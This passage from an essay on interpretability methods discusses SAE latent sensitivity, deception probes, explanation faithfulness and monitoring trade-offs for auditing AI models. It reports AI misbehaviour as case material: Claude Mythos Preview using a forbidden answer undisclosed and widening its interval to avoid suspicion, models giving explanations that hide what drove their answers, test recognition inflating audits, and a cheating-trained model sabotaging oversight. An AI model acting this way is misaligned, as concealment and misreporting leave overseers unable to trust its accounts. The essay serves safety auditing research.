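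These limits assume independent passages. If the 50 passages carry only as much information as 17 independent ones, a firing rate of up to 16 per cent remains possible. The claim that no unit represents concealment also covers every latent at once, so for an SAE with 65,536 latents, a Bonferroni correction raises the limit from 6 to about 25 per cent, even with 50 independent passages.

A latent can also miss passages that clearly fit its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fires, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts the latent fired on. They used an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

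In a blind test, human raters judged that 79 per cent of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from its real examples. The figure for further real examples was 83 per cent, so the new texts were not obviously at fault. One known cause of such failures is absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for mathematics, does not fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does. A general latent for deception could likewise fail to fire on financial fraud if the SAE has a separate latent for fraud.

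Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider SAEs, but their results provide little evidence about rare latents. They excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and among the rest, the correlation between frequency and sensitivity was only −0.06.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a problem that is worse for rarer latents. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 that keep only the *k* highest-scoring latents for each token, then measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase. As the SAEs grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and *k* rose with them, this rate fell from 65.0 to 58.5 per cent for rare latents and from 99.8 to 95.6 per cent for common ones.

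Width made little difference when varied separately from *k*. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 reduced the sensitivity of rare latents from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, although the SAEs reconstructed the activations better. Rare latents tend to lie close to the cutoff for selection, so a small change in wording can push them below a competing latent. Among active latents, 94.1 per cent of those closest to the cutoff became inactive in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it. A training objective that keeps active latents ranked above competing latents raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points.

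Huang and colleagues call a latent rare if it fires on 0.5 to 5 per cent of tokens, and they exclude less frequent latents from these averages. That would exclude the unit in the running example, which fires on 0.2 per cent of passages. Some of the losses may also be correct, because a latent for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes that word.

A model can also represent a concept that no individual SAE latent captures. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Gemma-2-27B on either its original activations or SAE latents from the same layer. Probes trained on the latents usually did equally well or slightly worse, although the latents improved some probes in a setting where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals. An analyst who finds no latent for deception should therefore also try a probe on the original activations, because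 the probe could combine a signal spread over many latents.

Audits sometimes treat inactive latents as evidence about intent. In a case from the April system card, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, but its overly broad search returned the answer they contained. The model used the answer without disclosing this, and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the access was accidental.

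Latents for cheating did fire once the answer appeared, so they could respond in that transcript. But how much we can infer from their not firing earlier depends on how often they fire when a model writes such a search deliberately. If they fire in 40 per cent of deliberate cases and almost never in accidental ones, their not firing lowers the odds that the search was deliberate by only about 40 per cent. A team could measure the firing rate for deliberate searches with staged cases. A claim that a concept is absent needs this kind of positive control as well as a large sample.

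### "This concept drove the decision"

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the reasons a language model gives for an answer match the concepts that affect that answer. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills but never gender.

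To measure the effect of a concept, they edit the question and calculate

Σ P(answer | edited question) × ln [ P(answer | edited question) / P(answer | original question) ]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If a concept has several alternative values, they average the results. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of a probability ratio, as information gain does, but here the two distributions come from an intervention on the question. For the nursing example it is 0.42. They then measure how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered, and define faithfulness as the correlation between the two measures across the concepts in a question.

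GPT-4o identified the concepts, wrote the edited questions and judged what each explanation cited. The study used 30 questions from each of two datasets and collected 50 answers to every version. With so few answers, plug-in estimates are noisy and biased upward. If a question has three fairly common answers, the estimated divergence between two sets of 50 answers drawn from the same distribution would average about 0.04.

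Matton and colleagues therefore fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects for all questions together. It assumes that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size, but lets their direction differ between questions. This assumption works like an informative prior on a table of counts.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined", but with the men's wealth removed from the question, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 but appeared in none of the model's explanations, while the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and appeared in all of them. Safety training may well have caused the model to avoid the question, but its explanations did not show that.

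Across the social-bias questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90 per cent credible intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is uncertain. GPT-3.5 also hid social bias more often, which may be worse than hiding a safety measure.

Scores on medical questions were lower, ranging from 0.30 to 0.50. For a patient with signs of an eating disorder, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

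These results concern models from 2024 or earlier. Matton and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes made errors when preparing the material. Like prediction difference analysis, their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

For a concept inside the model, steering can serve as the edit. To test whether an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview behaved well partly because it recognised tests, Anthropic suppressed several directions related to being tested or observed. The model then cooperated modestly more often with harmful instructions and other misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Recognising tests therefore seems to have improved some of the audit results. The small changes elsewhere are harder to interpret, because the directions may have captured only part of the concept.

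*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports two audits of image classifiers, one that stopped at labels and one that went on to test a change. In the first, the MILAN team asked whether blurring faces in the training images stops a classifier from learning to detect them. They labelled neurons in 12 models trained on blurred images and in their counterparts trained on the originals, then inspected by hand the neurons whose labels mentioned faces or parts of faces. They found 142 face neurons in the models trained on blurred images and 213 in their counterparts.

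Some neurons in the blurred group seemed to prefer female or Asian faces. The audit shows that face detectors formed despite the blurring, but not that they influenced any classification, because nobody tested the effect of deleting them. The count of face neurons may also be too low, because the search would miss any with a label such as "people".

The second was the experiment with misleading words, where deleting 13 of about 300 text-labelled neurons made the classifier more accurate. The labels identified candidate neurons, but only the deletions showed that text detectors had contributed to the errors.

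In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) used the model's errors to choose candidate concepts. One of their classifiers had learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them. For each misclassified image, they shifted the activations in the direction that would correct the answer. A concept scored highly for "waterbird" if the shifts that corrected missed waterbirds tended to switch it on, and the shifts that corrected landbirds mistaken for waterbirds tended to switch it off.

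Suppressing the top concepts raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird images by up to 17.9 percentage points. On celebrity photographs, where the model had learned to associate blond hair with gender, the gain was up to 10.4 points. Yet the correlation between the chosen concepts and gender averaged only about 0.16. The intervention shows that the concepts contributed to the errors, but the correlation is too weak to justify labeling them "gender".

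### False alarms and misses

The evidence a team needs also depends on what it will do with the result. When the unit in the running example fires on a passage from the original corpus, the chance of concealment is one in ten. Reviewing the passage is worthwhile if ignoring a real case would be more than nine times as bad as a wasted review, which is easily true for serious deception by a widely used model. If all the passages without concealment are near misses, only about one firing in 1,000 is correct, and a review is worthwhile only if ignoring a real case would be about 1,000 times as bad as a wasted review.

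A false alarm does more harm when the team acts on it than when the team only reviews it. Blocking the model's action interrupts legitimate work, and training the model to keep a latent inactive could hide the signal without changing the behaviour. Anthropic corrected some of the training problems it found through monitoring, but never used the latents' activations directly as a training signal.

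Misses are harder to notice because nobody reviews unflagged transcripts. The unit in the example does not flag 60 per cent of concealment cases. A team can monitor more latents to catch more cases, but 20 independent latents that each flag 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts would together flag about 18 per cent.

The toxic persona latent's activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the main test for misalignment. Malicious answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The early rise was a good reason to inspect the training data, but it would have been weak evidence that the model was already misaligned.

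The latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model again scored zero on the main test, but other tests of it did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

If a developer cites inactive deception latents as a reason to release a model, missing a deception is a worse error than a false alarm. The developer should therefore report how many staged deceptions the latents failed to detect, including those with new wording and those of kinds not used to choose the latents.
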